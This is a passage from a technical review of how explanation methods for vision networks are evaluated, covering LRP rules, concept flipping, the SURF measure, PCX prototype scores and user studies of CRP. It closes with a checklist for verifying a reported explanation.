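$$R_i = a_i \sum_j w_{ij}\,\frac{a_j}{z_j}\,c_j$$

After a ReLU, $a_j / z_j$ is 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one, which is the ReLU's derivative. The sum is therefore the ordinary gradient, and a unit's relevance equals its activation times its gradient. In a network built only from weighted sums, ReLUs and max pooling, a good flipping score for the epsilon rule is also a good score for activation times gradient. LRP's advantage in such networks must come from its other rules, which reduce noise.

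Heydari and colleagues point out that tests based on object locations or known answers have favoured the z+ rule for convolutional networks, so they don't take their own result as a reason to prefer the epsilon rule everywhere.

### What happens when a channel is set to zero

Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, reject deletion tests for concepts. They argue that nobody knows how to remove a concept completely without affecting the others. Setting it to zero might leave part of it in place or change other concepts. For example, if a channel has a value of 2 on plain asphalt and 6 on a wheel, zero doesn't mean "no wheel" and may be a value that the later layers never received during training.

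Their other objection is that the altered activations may be unlike those of any real image, which also applies to covering pixels. The problem grows as more channels are turned off. With one channel off, the activations may resemble those for an ordinary photograph without the feature, but with 300 of a layer's 512 channels off and the rest at full strength, they are unlike anything the network processed in training. The area over the curve weights these late steps as much as the early ones.

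In YOLOv6, switching off a channel in one branch can strengthen the combined signal, because the network's blocks sum several branches before applying a ReLU. For example, if a channel has a value of −3 in one branch and 4 in another, the sum is 1. Setting the channel to zero in the first branch raises the sum to 4.

An analyst can partly check for such effects by repeating the test with a replacement value other than zero, such as the channel's average over the dataset. If the ranking of methods changes, the choice of zero influenced the result.

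Flipping also favours some methods over others because it removes a channel entirely, whereas a gradient describes the response to a very small change. Suppose a channel has an activation of 9 and adds it to the logit, but only up to a limit of 5. A small change has no effect, so the gradient is zero and the channel goes to the bottom of the ranking, although removing it would lower the logit by 5. Dreyer and colleagues observed that gradients and the epsilon rule often produced the steepest fall at first, while the gamma and z+ rules often did better once many channels were off. A published explanation usually shows only a few channels, so the early part of the curve matters more for judging it than the total area.

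PIDNet's parallel branches make it unclear which channels to remove together. The branches differ in depth, so there is no natural set of layers to treat as one, and flipping channels in one branch leaves the other two running. Heydari and colleagues therefore restricted the test to the layers after the merge. Flipping could still be informative before the merge. Under their gate rule, every channel in the boundary branch has a relevance of zero. If switching off some of these channels changed the flood mask, the change would show how much influence the explanation leaves out.

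### Rebuilding the output from the explanation

Kumar and Ahuja propose to drop deletion and see whether the explanation alone can reproduce the network's output. Their measure, SURF, predicts the logit of class $i$ as

$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_k \alpha_{i,k}\, p_{i,k}$$

where $p_{i,k}$ is the amount of the class's concept $k$ in the image and $\alpha_{i,k}$ is the concept's importance for the class. If an image contains two units of wheel with an importance of 1.5 and one unit of road with an importance of 0.5, the predicted car logit is 3.5. If the network's logit is 4, the error is 0.5. SURF averages such errors over all classes, and it also measures what share of the predicted probability ends up on the wrong classes.

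They first tested the measure itself. They started with a perfect explanation, the last layer's own weights, then randomised the importances, and then the concepts as well. A sound measure should give a worse score at each step. The measure that accompanies ICE, one of the factorisation methods, still gave 100% when the importances were random, because it doesn't use them. The measure from another method, ConceptSHAP, gave the perfect explanation 9% and the fully random one 98%. With SURF, the misplaced share of probability rose from 0 for the perfect explanation to 0.862 with random importances and 0.883 when the concepts were random too.

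Kumar and Ahuja then applied SURF to seven methods for finding concepts, with five concepts per class, in a ResNet-50 that sorts images into object classes. Sparse autoencoders did best, misplacing 0.195 of the probability. CRAFT misplaced 0.878, almost the same as random concepts, although it still matched the network's predicted class in 90.6% of cases. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the seven methods is faithful.

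That verdict is harsh on methods such as CRAFT, which find the concepts of one class from images of that class. SURF also tests what those concepts predict for images of other classes, so an explanation of cars can lose points for its car score on a picture of a cat. The test is still a useful warning that predicting the right class is easy and is little evidence that the explanation is right.

SURF can't replace concept flipping for CRP because it covers only a network's last linear layer, where LRP's scores add up to the logit almost by construction. In earlier layers, a channel's effect on the output changes from image to image, so no fixed list of importances can describe it. Kumar and Ahuja leave those layers to future work. They also didn't run their randomisation check on deletion tests, so they support their criticism of those tests with argument and earlier work on pixels. In the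 flood study, concept flipping did distinguish a ranking by relevance from a random one.

### Testing prototypes

A prototype is an average over many predictions, so it can be wrong even if every relevance vector behind it is right. Dreyer and colleagues (2023) score PCX in five ways:

- Faithfulness is concept flipping with the order taken from the nearest prototype of the class instead of from the prediction's own explanation.
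- Stability is the cosine similarity between matching prototypes from different subsets of the training images.
- Sparseness is higher the less a prototype resembles a vector with equal values for all concepts. The vector (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) has a cosine similarity of 0.69 with the uniform one.
- Coverage is the share of new predictions that land in the right cluster. The test uses eight ImageNet classes from one animal family as clusters with known answers, so guessing would score 12.5%.
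- Outlier detection is the AUC from the earlier test of telling eight such classes from five relatives.

Each cell gives the results for VGG-16, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0, averaged over layers:

| Measure | Epsilon rule | Composite of LRP rules | Maximum activation | Mean activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 12.2, 14.2, 7.4 | 12.6, 13.6, 7.5 | 11.9, 12.5, 6.3 | 11.1, 13.1, 5.9 |
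| Stability | 91.7, 90.6, 96.1 | 98.1, 99.0, 99.0 | 99.3, 99.2, 99.1 | 98.7, 98.8, 92.8 |
| Sparseness | 37.1, 36.6, 37.0 | 21.0, 22.8, 14.0 | 7.1, 4.9, 9.8 | 11.4, 12.2, 24.0 |
| Coverage | 56.4, 66.5, 71.3 | 42.3, 56.5, 50.2 | 27.5, 39.5, 36.1 | 24.8, 41.6, 36.1 |
| Outlier detection | 70.9, 78.8, 82.8 | 65.6, 73.3, 68.2 | 54.3, 57.7, 57.3 | 55.8, 60.8, 60.2 |

Outlier detection with activations never scores above 61 and is barely useful. The epsilon rule is 15 to 23 points ahead of mean activation. The standard errors for coverage and outlier detection are at most 0.5 points, so chance doesn't explain the gap. The methods hardly differ in faithfulness. On VGG-16, the epsilon rule is only 3% ahead of maximum activation.

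The results also support the link between the epsilon rule and gradients. On VGG-16 and ResNet-18, activation times gradient is as faithful as the epsilon rule, and its outlier detection score is within half a point. On EfficientNet-B0, which uses other activation functions and gates, the AUC drops from 82.8 with the epsilon rule to 72.9 with activation times gradient.

Activation scores best on stability, but partly because its sparseness is low, and nearly uniform vectors always resemble each other. The test may also be easy. If each subset leaves out a different tenth of the images, as is usual in this kind of test, any two subsets share eight ninths of their images.

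The composite's low coverage matters to anyone who wants to use the same relevance scores for every purpose. Rules that ignore negative contributions tend to erase the differences between classes, and the clusters depend on those differences. The comparison didn't include the gamma rule on its own, so it is unclear whether this rule, the best compromise for reading single explanations, would also produce good prototypes.

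Adding prototypes improved coverage, outlier detection and sparseness but reduced stability. It had no clear effect on faithfulness when Dreyer and colleagues removed every concept in turn, but it improved faithfulness when they removed only the top 10%. A close prototype is better than a broad average at identifying the few most important concepts, but the two seem to order the rest equally well.

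The coverage test probably overstates how well PCX separates strategies within a class, because relevance depends on the logit it starts from. If two channels both have an activation of 5, with weights of 1 and 0.2 for "lion" and of 0.2 and 1 for "tiger", their relevances are 5 and 1 when explaining "lion" and 1 and 5 when explaining "tiger". The choice of class alone separates the vectors. For a detector's clusters of white and dark cars, relevance always starts from the "car" logit, so the choice of class can't separate them.

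All these scores come from image classifiers. Heydari and colleagues report none of them for their car and flood prototypes, and I found no equivalent figures for other detectors or segmentation networks. The stability test would be the easiest to add, since it needs no new labels. An analyst could refit the four car clusters on different subsets of the 435 training images and check whether the ambulances get their own prototype each time.

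### Whether explanations help people

Achtibat and colleagues tested whether CRP helps people find a shortcut. They fine-tuned two VGG-16 image classifiers and taught one of them to rely on a thick black border around the picture. Participants saw explanations for images with the border and judged whether it had influenced the prediction. They came from Amazon Mechanical Turk and needed no technical background. Five groups of 25 people each saw explanations from a different method.

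| Method | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| CRP with reference images | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

Ordinary LRP heatmaps and SHAP, another attribution method, fell between Grad-CAM and integrated gradients. Achtibat and colleagues report that CRP's lead in accuracy over every other method is statistically significant. Their error margins, such as 2.4 points on the 89.1%, are what about 175 independent answers would give, which would be seven from each of 25 people. One person's answers aren't fully independent, so the true margins are probably wider, but CRP's lead is large enough that this is unlikely to overturn the result.

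People using CRP still blamed the border in 27% of the cases where it had no effect. If an auditor checked 1,000 predictions and the border had influenced 100 of them, the auditor would correctly flag 89 and wrongly flag 247, so only about a quarter of the flags would be right. The participants also knew which artefact to look for, whereas an audit has to find shortcuts that nobody has thought of. Achtibat and colleagues name this prior knowledge and the participants' varying expertise as limits of the study.

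Participants' confidence did not reliably reflect their performance. The group with integrated gradients was the most confident, at about 77%, although its answers were close to guesses. The CRP group was nearly as confident but rated its explanations the least clear. Ranking methods only by whether people say they like or trust the explanations can therefore give the wrong order.

This affects how to read the survey by Kůr and colleagues, whose volunteers rated written descriptions of concepts without solving a task. When the volunteers agreed with both the described pattern and the highlighted area, they found the explanation useful in 89% of answers. Only 33% found the combined summary more helpful than the separate descriptions. The survey suggests that a good heatmap for each concept matters more than polished text, but it doesn't show whether either helps people spot a mistake.

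*ConEx* (2026) is a newer study whose design would suit CRP. Its 58 participants see an image with one concept highlighted and choose the matching explanation from five candidates of the same class, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. They also describe each concept they recognise in one or two words. If participants use similar words for the same concept and different words for different concepts, the concepts probably have distinct meanings.

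*FaCT* (2025) tests whether heatmaps affect how interpretable people find a concept. Participants rate each concept from ten example images, shown either with or without heatmaps, and nobody sees both versions of the same concept. The study has 460 questions in ten groups and 38 complete responses, so each question gets only about four ratings.

A brief search found no user study from 2025 or 2026 on object detectors. The border experiment would be easy to adapt because Yamauchi and colleagues have already trained a detector to rely on a planted marker. Participants could compare it with one trained normally. A more realistic study would show people correct and incorrect boxes and measure whether the explanation helps them distinguish the two.

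### Checking a reported explanation

Suppose a report states that a network segmented a bus mainly by its yellow and black colouring, and supports this with one channel, a heatmap and some reference images. A reader with access to the network can check the claim as follows:

1. Look up the starting output, the layer and the LRP rule, then the channel's share of the layer's relevance. If the share is 4%, "mainly" is wrong whatever the pictures show.
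2. Switch off the channel and record the change in the bus logits. Do the same with random channels and with equally active ones. The reported channel should have a clearly larger effect.
3. Repeat this with the channel's average value in place of zero.
4. Recolour the bus in the image and see whether the mask changes.
5. Show the reference images to people who haven't seen the channel's name, and ask them to describe what the images share.
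6. If the report also calls the prediction unusual, refit the prototypes on other training images and check whether PCX still flags it. Then count how many correct masks the same threshold flags.
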